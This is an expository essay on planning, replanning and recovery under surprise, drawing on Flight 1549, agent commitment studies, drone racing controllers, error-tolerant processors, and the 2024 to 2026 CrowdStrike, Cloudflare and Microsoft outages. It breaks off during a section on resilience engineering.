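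Traffic simulations are consistent with this formula, though they don't test it directly. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) simulated cars with adaptive cruise control at a bottleneck. Shorter time gaps between cars raised the flow, but stronger acceleration made hardly any difference unless the gaps were also shorter. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) found that a motorway lost capacity after a slip road mainly because of safe following distances and the low speed of merging cars, whereas the usual explanation is queues near the merging point.

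Other drivers can also cut into the gap a cautious car leaves, forcing it to brake. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) modelled this on a road where half the cars were automated. Capacity fell by about 1 per cent if each cut-in disturbed traffic for 5 seconds and by about 9 per cent if the disturbance lasted 25 seconds. The range is wide because the length of the disturbance was an assumption.

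### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used a simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. In the tests, described in its accident report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), pilots started from a point just before the bird strike and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed safely in 8 of 15 usable runs: five of seven at one LaGuardia runway, two of six at another, and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey.

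These pilots knew what was about to happen and what they were supposed to do. The real crew had to notice the strike, find out how much thrust they had left and choose where to go. In one further run, the NTSB allowed 35 seconds for this and had the pilot head for the LaGuardia runway with the best success rate in the earlier runs. The aircraft didn't reach the runway.

One run can't establish the odds, but arithmetic supports the result. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 gliding without engines loses about 1,600 feet a minute and covers about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet. In 35 seconds it loses roughly 930 feet, or 2.3 miles of range. Flight 1549 was also getting farther from the LaGuardia runway as its range shrank.

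CBS News reported that the aircraft would have made it back, "barely", if Sullenberger had turned at once. This shows what the aircraft could do, but is weak evidence of whether he chose well, because the immediate turn is a nominal optimum for a crew with a reaction time of zero. Judging him against it is like calculating a driver's stopping distance without vt, the distance the car travels before the driver brakes. A fair test compares the options that remained once the crew understood the situation.

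Even the immediate turn failed in 7 of the 15 runs, and a failed return could have meant a crash in one of the most crowded cities in the world. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", since the aircraft would have had nowhere else to land if it fell short. The river was long and wide enough to leave more room for error than a runway. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reports that Airbus told investigators a return was "technically feasible" but that the river landing seemed the most appropriate decision.

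The rules for certifying aircraft were based on a similarly mistaken assumption that an aircraft landing on water would descend at an angle of about half a degree. When pilots tried this in the simulator without engine power, 11 of 12 usable runs ended at angles between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The only pilot who did better was an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. Flight 1549 touched down at 3.4 degrees, and the steep descent contributed to the fuselage damage.

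The crew's checklist didn't allow for their lack of time either. Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude and engine failure was most likely there. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to recover, and the crew never reached the part about landing on water.

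Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, straight after the strike. This kept the electrical power on and preserved the automatic protection against stalling. If the crew had followed the checklist in order, they would not have reached that step in time.

Swissair Flight 111 had a similar problem in 1998. The smoke checklist would have taken its crew 20 to 30 minutes, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the fire. The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. It also recommended that guidelines for emergency checklists consider exit points, such as an instruction to skip to a later step if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet.

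## When to abandon a plan and make a new one

An exit point in a checklist sets in advance when to give up part of a plan. Without one, the people or machines carrying out the plan must decide as they go. Reconsidering takes time, during which the situation changes, and the old plan is often still the best one. But if they never reconsider, they may finish a plan that no longer makes sense.

### Planning against the clock

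Suppose a warehouse robot has to plan a route before it delivers a parcel. An anytime algorithm suits this task because it finds a rough answer quickly, keeps improving it, and can return its best answer so far whenever it has to stop. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy developed the idea in the late 1980s.

If a robot's best route after t seconds of planning takes 60 + 100/t seconds to drive (invented figures), planning for 5 seconds gives a total of 85 seconds, planning for 10 gives 80, and planning for 20 gives 85. The robot should set off once another second of planning would shorten the drive by less than a second. If other robots keep moving boxes, the map becomes more outdated during planning, which might add 3 seconds to the drive for each second spent. Each second of planning then adds 4 seconds to the total, before counting the time saved by a better route, and the robot should set off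 after 5 seconds. Engineers can calculate when to set off only if they know roughly how fast plans improve and how fast they become outdated.

Model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control, replans continually while the machine is moving. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, describe the cycle. The computer starts from the machine's current state and uses a model to find the commands that minimise a cost over the next N steps,

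c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_N),

where xₖ is the predicted state at step k and uₖ the command. It carries out only the first command, observes the new state and starts again. Successive problems are nearly identical, so the computer can begin each search from the previous solution, which makes the method fast enough for moving machines. But it looks only N steps ahead, and its model treats the future as certain, so engineers usually add cautious assumptions about what the machine can do.

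### Bold and cautious agents

Replanning after every step makes sense only if planning is quick. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a system for studying when to replan, in which a simulated robot, or agent, acts in a simulated world that changes unpredictably. Experimenters can set how fast the world changes and how the agent divides its time between thinking and acting.

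Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation. Their agent moved around a grid and scored by reaching holes before they vanished, while new holes appeared elsewhere. They varied how fast the world changed and how long the agent took to plan, and measured its score as a share of the highest possible. A "bold" agent finished each plan before making another, while a "cautious" one replanned after every step.

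Suppose a hole is 10 moves away and each move takes one unit of time. If planning takes as long as 4 moves, a bold agent, which plans once, arrives after 14 units, and a cautious agent, which replans before every move, arrives after 50. If planning takes only a tenth as long as a move, they arrive after 10.1 and 11 units. Caution then adds little delay, and it lets the agent switch to a better hole on the way.

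The experiments followed this pattern, with bold agents winning when planning was slow and cautious agents catching up in fast-changing worlds when planning was quick. Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned early if its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change. This agent stopped to plan only when its old plan was certainly useless. The approach requires an agent to detect that a plan has failed without making a new one, which is easy when the target is a hole that has disappeared.

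In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and earned more for putting tiles of the right shape in a hole. The more committed agents ignored new options that conflicted with their current plan, unless one was important enough to trigger an override. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted long enough for the agent to move 80,000 squares.

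The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, though at the slowest and fastest rates the difference could have been due to chance. Commitment helped most at the rates in between. In the slowest world the agents usually had time to think about everything, and in the fastest both failed at nearly every task. Pollack's explanation is that faster change brings more options to waste time on, but also makes each missed opportunity more harmful. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment made no difference. The main experiment didn't vary planning time, so it doesn't test Kinny and Georgeff's finding about planning that takes little time.

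In both studies the experimenters fixed the agent's policy in advance. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent decide as it went whether to reconsider. It guessed the distance to the nearest new hole by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it estimated had appeared since its last decision. If the average distance was 12 squares and it estimated three new holes, the guess was 4 squares. The agent reconsidered unless its target was closer than that.

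They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps on a grid 20 squares wide. When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

The agent's rule compares distances but doesn't count the time that planning takes. Slower planning gives more holes time to appear, so the agent reconsidered more often when reconsidering took the most time. That may be why its lead over the bold agent disappeared. Schut and Wooldridge also gave the agent the rates at which its world changed, which stayed constant, and left learning them to later work.

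### A racing line with no thrust to spare

Song and colleagues tested a similar choice on real machines. They compared three ways to fly a small drone through seven gates as fast as possible:

- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses model predictive control to keep the drone at the planned place at each moment.
- Contouring control plans a path in advance but decides the timing during the flight, by weighing progress along the path against distance from it.
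- A neural network converts the drone's current state directly into commands, after learning by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning).

They designed all three controllers around the same simple model of the drone. In simulation, they flew each controller from 50 random starting positions, first using that model with small changes to thrust and drag, then using a more realistic model. Finally, they flew a real drone.

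| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the conditions closest to the forecast, the learned controller's laps were on average 4.5 per cent slower than those of the drone tracking a trajectory. This is a small loss of speed for the added robustness, since the tracking drone failed in more than half of those runs and crashed straight after launch in real flight.

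The fastest possible trajectory is fragile because it uses all the available thrust. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s and can accelerate sideways at up to 40 m/s² (invented figures). Its tightest turn has a radius of v²/a, or 10 metres. If a weak battery reduces the acceleration by 5 per cent, the radius grows to about 10.5 metres, and after a quarter turn the drone is half a metre off course, with no spare thrust to correct the error. A plan that used only 90 per cent of the thrust could absorb the loss. The drone would take the turn about 5 per cent more slowly, since speed through a turn of fixed radius is proportional to the square root of the acceleration.

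An earlier team had already tried this remedy on the same track, planning for less thrust than the drone could deliver. The team completed every lap, but the average lap took 6.12 seconds, 14 per cent longer than the learned controller's real laps. However, the learned controller failed in 15 per cent of its attempts, so an owner who couldn't afford to lose drones might reasonably choose the slower method.

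### What the learned controller did differently

In Tileworld terms, trajectory tracking was cautious about its commands, which it recalculated continually, but bold about its trajectory, because it never reconsidered whether the drone could still keep to the timetable. A drone that fell behind could cut a corner to catch up, or attempt a manoeuvre it couldn't perform.

The learned controller had no timetable. At each step of training it earned a reward equal to

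previous distance to the next gate − current distance − a small penalty for fast rotation,

with 10 points added for finishing and 10 taken away for a crash. If the drone drifted wide, the controller simply headed for the gate from its new position. It also flew closer to the middle of the gates, which left more room for error.

Song and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from the learning method or from the goal. A network trained to follow the fastest trajectory did so less accurately than model predictive control, and both failed on the realistic model. A network trained to make progress towards the gates passed every gate, even without random variation in its training, so the goal explains most of the difference. For the main comparison, they also varied thrust and drag during training, which protects the controller against a range of errors, much as an uncertainty set does.

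On a more powerful drone, the learned controller reached full throttle and still completed all 15 laps. During one flight an old battery lost a lot of voltage, and the only result was a slower lap. Using all the thrust is therefore dangerous only when the plan doesn't allow a later arrival.

These flights took place in a hall where 36 cameras measured the drone's position almost perfectly. The learned controller beat three professional pilots there in June 2022, but it had the advantage of these measurements as well as faster reactions.

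### Races against human pilots

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that had to rely on one onboard camera and its motion sensors. In April 2025 it won a tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that no AI-controlled drone had previously beaten a human pilot in an international competition. The drone completed two laps of an 11-gate track in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and its opponents did not finish. In the final, the organisers recorded no finishing time for either drone.

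The Delft drone's neural network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, and the drone reached about 100 km/h on the track. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes an entry with separate planning and control that reached 43 km/h in the time trial. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of separating planning from control.

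The Delft team trained six controllers with different balances of speed and safety. The slowest took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and succeeded in five of seven flights. Seven flights are too few to measure that controller's reliability well, but Bahnam and colleagues report a clear trade-off between speed and robustness across the controllers.

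A human won the next championship, in January 2026. Bernama reports that the Technology Innovation Institute's drone flew the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, with the Delft team second at 12.832. But the institute's drone lost a best-of-nine final to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead and flew cleanly, while the drone had occasional crashes that set it back. With the score at four heats each, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover after a fall and their drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting and disturbed air from nearby drones could also make it lose control.

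In a 2025 race between four autonomous drones, the Delft team's drone took an early lead and then flew into a slower drone it was trying to lap, because it could not detect other drones.

### Events that no plan covers

The Delft engineers knew there would be other drones on the track, but Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that autonomous machines will also meet things their designers never considered, such as later inventions, unfamiliar countries and combinations of events too numerous to check. They want machines to respond sensibly the first time. Their example is a video from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, in which drivers turn round and drive away after seeing the wave or, probably in some cases, only other cars turning.

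Marron and colleagues propose giving machines general rules, such as slowing down when they can't make sense of a situation. Engineers would separately define, for each machine, what counts as not making sense and what slowing down means. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery robot in a factory might stop at once. A robot that finds a large object in its way could prod it to see whether it is an empty box. A machine should also notice when an action keeps failing, have other ways to finish its task and ask for help. A car in an empty lane beside a long queue should probably join the queue, because the other drivers may know that the lane is blocked.

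They also suggest that machines record an object's properties, such as size and movement, before its category. Many systems can record an object only if it belongs to a known category, so they may misclassify or discard anything new. Recording properties first could let a system respond to objects it can't classify.

General rules shorten the designer's list of events, but someone still has to define "danger" well enough for a machine to recognise a wave it has never seen. A wrong definition could make a car stop on a motorway for no reason. Some of the proposals also require sensors and actuators that the machine doesn't need for its normal work, and Marron and colleagues don't estimate the cost of this extra hardware.

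Their paper contains no experiments, but the Tileworld results support one of its ideas, since the agent that detected when its target had vanished did better than agents that kept replanning. The Delft drone provides a little more evidence. Hard turns overloaded its accelerometer, which made it estimate its position wrongly and crash. The team then programmed it to compare the sensor's readings with a model of its own motion and use the model when the two disagreed. With the fastest time-trial controller, it completed two of four flights before the change and all three flights afterwards.

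In both cases, though, the designers knew about the event before they wrote the response. Kinny and Georgeff themselves made the holes vanish, and the Delft team added its check after the crashes. A direct test of the proposals would expose a machine to events its designers had not been told about, and compare it with a similar machine built without these rules.

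## Fast recovery in place of failure prevention

Engineers who can't foresee what will go wrong can still make a system quick to recover. Sometimes this also takes fewer resources than preventing failures. Some experimental computer chips save energy by allowing small errors and correcting them, and some companies release software many times a day because they can quickly undo a bad change. The approach works only if a failure leaves the means of recovery intact.

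### Availability

The availability of a system is the share of the time that it works. If it runs for an average time T between failures and then takes an average time R to recover,

availability = T / (T + R).

Suppose a pump runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000/1,010, or about 99.0 per cent. Doubling the time between failures (2,000/2,010) or halving the repair time (1,000/1,005) raises availability to the same value, about 99.5 per cent, because availability depends only on the ratio of repair time to time between failures.

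Engineers can make failures rarer or recovery faster, whichever is cheaper. Recovery time is also easier to measure. Engineers have to watch many pumps for a long time to confirm that a pump runs for ten years between failures, but a town can check that a crew can replace one in an hour by switching it off on a dry afternoon and timing the crew.

The formula treats a system as either working or not. *Control Challenges* (Zhu, 2020) instead measures recovery from an unanticipated event by the total performance lost after it. On this measure, losing a quarter of a service for four hours is as bad as losing all of it for one hour, so engineers can also reduce the loss by limiting how far a failure spreads. Neither measure suits a system that can't survive its first failure, such as a rocket that buckles in flight.

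### A processor that runs without its safety margin

Lowering a processor's voltage saves energy, because the energy it uses is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, but it also slows the signals inside the chip. At each tick of the clock, small storage circuits called flip-flops record the signals that have reached them, and if a signal arrives late, the flip-flop records a wrong value. Manufacturers therefore set the voltage high enough for the slowest signal on the slowest chip to arrive on time in the worst conditions.

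Das, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction*, calculated this margin for 33 copies of an experimental processor. The slowest chip needed 1.76 volts at 25°C. They added 0.10 volts for heat and 0.18 for dips in the power supply, which meant running every chip at 2.04 volts. But a typical chip made no errors until its voltage was lowered to 1.63. Since (1.63/2.04)² is about 0.64, running it at 1.63 volts should save 36 per cent of the energy, and they measured a saving of 35 per cent.

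Their method, called Razor, finds that voltage by letting the chip make errors. Each flip-flop at risk is paired with a shadow latch, which records the same signal about half a clock cycle later. If the two values differ, the signal was late. The chip then replaces the wrong value with the one in the shadow latch, cancels any work based on the error and continues. A controller counts the errors, lowering the voltage when there are too few and raising it when there are too many.

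Das and colleagues found that the chips used the least energy when errors affected about 0.1 per cent of cycles. At that rate, they used on average about 50 per cent less energy than at 2.04 volts. At the voltage where errors began, only about one cycle in 100 million was affected. Lowering the voltage further saved more energy until the error rate passed 0.1 per cent, when corrections quickly cancelled the gain. Only 207 of the 2,801 flip-flops needed protection, and the extra circuits added less than 3 per cent to the chip's power use.

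At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, an error occurs on average every 1,000 cycles. If each correction took five cycles (an invented figure), the processor would still do useful work 99.5 per cent of the time. The user would not notice the errors, even though one would occur about every eight millionths of a second.

### Catching errors before they are stored

Razor still needs some safety margin. The value in the shadow latch has to be right, so the designers must keep the voltage high enough for even the slowest signal to reach the latch in time. They also added 2,388 small delay circuits to stop fast signals from the next cycle arriving early and overwriting the value. These circuits account for most of the extra power.

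The chip also has to correct an error before writing the result to memory, because the shadow latch keeps the right value only briefly. Das and colleagues put an extra stage before memory to allow time for the check. A flip-flop can also get stuck between 0 and 1 if the signal changes just as the clock ticks, so they added a detector that treats this as an error.

When a program switched to more demanding work, the error rate jumped to about 15 per cent until the controller raised the voltage. The chip ran more slowly but still gave correct results. The control loop could react slowly because the shadow latches dealt with each error in the meantime.

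### Razor in later chips

Bull, Das and colleagues (2011), in *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction*, tried Razor on a faster processor that was closer to a commercial design. Across 87 chips, it reduced the highest power use by 52 per cent, from 100 to 48 milliwatts, and the power use of a typical chip by 43 per cent.

These figures compare Razor with a fixed worst-case voltage. A manufacturer could instead use sensors to adjust each chip's voltage, keeping a margin for dips too sudden for the sensors to catch. Razor saved 30 per cent on the typical chip compared with an optimistic version of this method, which is a fairer estimate of what error correction adds. The protection itself increased power use by 9.4 per cent, about three times the increase in the earlier processor, because more circuits needed monitoring and results had to pass through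 two extra stages before the chip stored them.

The newer chip was also more brittle in one respect, because many of its signals began arriving late at nearly the same clock frequency. Its designers had balanced the processor's stages to take about the same time, since a stage that finishes early wastes part of the cycle. On one chip, 4 of the 550 detectors detected errors at 1.1 gigahertz and 122 did at 1.2. Correction kept the results correct up to 1.6 gigahertz, with a rapidly growing loss of speed, but failed beyond that frequency.

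Bull and colleagues list other experimental chips that used 22 to 33 per cent less energy. Commercial processors have mostly used milder methods, such as sensors that slow the clock when the voltage dips. These keep more of the margin but don't require the chip to undo its own work.

### Restarting part of a program

In the early 2000s, David Patterson at Berkeley and Armando Fox at Stanford led a project called recovery-oriented computing. They argued that engineers should accept that software bugs, hardware faults and operator mistakes will happen, and concentrate on recovering from them quickly. Restarting a program fixes many failures, even when nobody knows the cause, because it returns the program to a well-tested state. But a full restart is slow and interrupts every user.

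In *Microreboot* (2004), George Candea and colleagues at Stanford proposed restarting part of a program instead of all of it. They divided an auction website's program into components that could restart separately, and kept its important data outside them. Restarting the whole server process took about 19 seconds, while restarting one component typically took about half a second. Restarting components instead of the whole process cut the average number of failed requests per recovery from 3,917 to 78.

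At those rates, 50 unnecessary microreboots do about as much harm as one full restart. An operator can therefore try a microreboot at the first sign of trouble, without waiting for a reliable diagnosis, and restart larger parts if it doesn't help. Microreboots share a weakness with Razor, though. If the faulty component has already written bad data to storage, restarting it won't repair the data.

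### Error budgets and deliberate failures

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Google's engineers, describes a way to decide how much failure to accept. A team sets a target for its service, such as working 99.9 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.1 per cent is its error budget, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can keep releasing new features until failures use up the budget, and then they stop and work on reliability.

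Faster recovery allows more failures within the same budget. A budget of 43 minutes covers four failures that take ten minutes each to fix, or 21 that take two minutes each. This matters to developers because, according to the book, about 70 per cent of outages come from changes to a running system. A team that never uses its budget may be giving up useful releases for reliability that its users don't need.

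A service that rarely fails can also make the systems that depend on it fragile. Google's internal service Chubby failed so rarely that engineers built other services that couldn't work without it. Google responded by deliberately shutting Chubby down in any quarter when real failures hadn't lowered its availability to the target. These shutdowns exposed the dependent services while engineers were ready to fix them.

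Netflix uses deliberate failures more routinely. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss. In September 2014 Amazon restarted many of the machines it rented to customers, including 218 of Netflix's roughly 2,700 database servers. Twenty-two of the 218 didn't restart successfully, but automatic systems replaced them and Netflix reported no downtime. This is good evidence that the practice worked for lost servers, the failure Netflix had rehearsed, but weaker evidence that it would work for a fault that affects every server at once.

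### Do faster releases cause more failures?

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research group now at Google that surveys software teams. In its 2019 report, the best-performing teams released software 208 times as often as the worst, their releases were a seventh as likely to cause a failure, and they recovered from failures 2,604 times faster.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that the fast teams would have about 30 times as many failures, because they made 208 times as many releases with a seventh of the failure rate. But they recovered from each failure so quickly that their total downtime would still be nearly 90 times lower.

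The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the numbers are teams' own estimates and DORA grouped the teams by the same measures it then compared, which guarantees some difference between the groups. Skilled teams with good tools may also be both faster and more reliable, without either causing the other. In the 2024 report, the second-fastest group had a failure rate of 20 per cent, while the next group down had 10 per cent. Small, frequent releases are easier to check and undo, so they needn't increase downtime, but the surveys don't show that releasing faster makes software more reliable.

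### CrowdStrike, July 2024

A system built for fast response can also spread a failure quickly. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. New versions of its program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But attackers change their methods faster than this process could deliver updates. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company therefore had a second channel, Rapid Response Content, which sent new descriptions of suspicious behaviour without changing the program's code. These updates went through automatic checks but not a staged release.

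According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the defect was that one type of update could refer to 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, while the program supplied only 20. In tests and in the first updates of this type, the 21st entry was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The automatic checker was also written on the assumption that the program would supply 21.

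On 19 July 2024 a CrowdStrike update required a program to check for a specific value in the 21st place of a list. The list was shorter than that, so the program read past its end. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

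Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but did little for those already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. These often couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the withdrawal.

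CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the program check the length of its list before reading it. It also began testing every update inside the software that interprets it. CrowdStrike now releases rapid updates to successively larger groups of computers, pausing after each group to check for problems, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. A program scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits to examine. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because bot operators change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

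On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the access permissions on a database. A query that built a file of traits for a program then began to return duplicate rows. The program had set aside memory for at most 200 traits, more than three times the 60 or so it normally used. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the program stopped with an error instead of ignoring the extra rows. Websites that depended on the program began showing error pages.

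The engineers were updating the database one part at a time, so each new file might be good or bad depending on which part produced it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down.

An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after errors first affected customers' traffic. The engineers weren't confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They sent out an earlier version at 14:30, after which most traffic flowed normally, and restored the last services at 17:06. Most of the delay came from finding the cause, so a faster way to distribute the repair would have saved little time.

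Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most changes to its settings gradually and could reverse them automatically. If a program can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file, some services let traffic through without the usual check, while others block it, depending on which would do less harm. Cloudflare also created emergency routes into 18 important internal services and practised using them with more than 200 staff.

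### What staged release costs

In a staged release, engineers send a change to a small group, watch for trouble, and continue only if they find none. This limits the damage from bad updates but delays good ones for everyone else.

Suppose a security company protects a million computers (all figures are invented). It sends each update to 1 per cent of them, to another 9 per cent after an hour, and to the rest two hours later. The average wait is

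0.09 × 1 + 0.90 × 3 = 2.79 hours.

If attackers break into 10 unprotected computers an hour, the wait adds about 28 break-ins per update. Suppose also that one update in 10,000 crashes every computer that receives it, and that the first stage always reveals the fault. Staging then prevents 990,000 crashes once in every 10,000 updates, an average of 99 per update. If a break-in and a crash are equally harmful, staging is worthwhile as long as attackers break into fewer than about 35 computers an hour. If a break-in is ten times as harmful, that limit falls to about 3.5.

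The company can reduce the loss by shortening the stages. With stages of five and ten minutes instead of one and two hours, the average wait falls to about 14 minutes and the limits rise twelvefold. Short stages are enough to catch faults that appear immediately. CrowdStrike's update crashed a computer the next time the operating system reported a certain kind of activity, so a short trial on 1 per cent of its customers' machines would probably have exposed the fault. If the damage had fallen in proportion, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

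Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". Its next outage, on 5 December 2025, supports this. Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw had the maximum danger rating of 10.0. TechInformed reports that Cloudflare had already sent out new protective rules when it also changed an internal testing tool. That second change caused an outage of about 25 minutes, affecting 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Releasing the second change in stages would not have delayed the protective rules, which were already in place.

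Some customers still have to receive each change first. Cloudflare now sends some changes to customers who use its free service before those who pay, which resembles Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, with the free customers taking the risk. CrowdStrike's customers can choose to wait, but they benefit only if other customers install the update first and discover its faults. If all of them waited a day, they would learn nothing about the update and be exposed to new attacks for a day longer.

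### Outages in 2026

Cloudflare's efforts to make its network safer caused another outage on 20 February 2026. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), engineers wanted to automate a risky manual task, removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new program should have fetched only the blocks awaiting deletion, but its request was missing a value, so it received the full list and began deleting everything on it.

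The program removed the blocks gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 were gone. At that rate, removing them all would have taken more than three hours, and stopping the program within 25 minutes would have saved about half of the blocks that were lost. But no automatic check was ready to halt the program when customers lost service, so the gradual removal was not a proper staged release.

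Restoring service took much longer than stopping the program. Many customers could switch their addresses back on themselves, but for about 300 address blocks the program had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers finished restoring these settings at 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the trouble began, although Tuber and Trumic give the total as 6 hours and 7 minutes. Cloudflare was still building a system that would have let it quickly restore a saved copy of the earlier settings.

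A staged release would have been unlikely to catch the fault that caused the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the faulty change began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the fault because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

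The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft (2026) says three ordinary conditions together exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Without the defect, the servers could have handled all three. A trial of any length would have caught the defect only if it had included a similar load on similar machines.

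Microsoft's system for coping with lost servers then made the outage worse by automatically moving their traffic to the servers still running. Suppose, for illustration, that ten servers each run at 75 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 83 per cent. If two fail, the load rises to 94 per cent, and if three fail, the last seven would need to run at 107 per cent. Moving traffic protects users when servers fail for separate reasons, but when load causes the failures, each one makes the next more likely, much as happened when generators disconnected in the Iberian blackout.

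According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and barriers failed to keep the failure within one group of servers. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in the affected group had stopped responding. Engineers reversed the software change, but they also had to disconnect the servers in batches, repair them and restart them before letting traffic return.

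## Resilience engineering: how people and organisations handle events outside the design

Automatic recovery works for the failures its designers had in mind. The people on duty have to handle the others, and resilience engineering studies how they cope and what helps them. The field grew out of a run of NASA accidents around 2000, including the loss of two Mars probes in 1999 and of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Its founding book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), was edited by the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, David Woods of Ohio State University, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has since severely criticised Hollnagel's later work.

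The field's central claim is that much of a system's ability to handle surprises comes from people. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods argues that plans, procedures and automation always leave gaps, because resources are limited and conditions keep changing. People fill these gaps, often so smoothly that managers far from the work don't notice. Those managers may then cut the spare time or staff that people relied on to fill them.

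### Running out of capacity

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch beyond normal limits in response to a surprise by bringing in new resources, changing priorities or working differently. Woods starts from the fact that every unit, whether a nurse, a fire crew or a company, can handle only a limited range of events. Each event uses some of the unit's capacity and leaves less for the next, and a unit with none left is saturated. The risk of saturation depends on how the remaining capacity compares with upcoming demands, so a unit can be coping well and still be close to saturation.

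Suppose a flood crew can handle six jobs at once, each job takes two hours, and a new one arrives every ten minutes (these figures are invented). A neighbouring crew needs 30 minutes to get there. The seventh job will arrive 60 minutes after the first, so the crew has to call for help by minute 30, when it has only four jobs and seems to be managing. If it waits until it has six jobs, at minute 50, help arrives at minute 80, when two jobs are already waiting and a third is just coming in.

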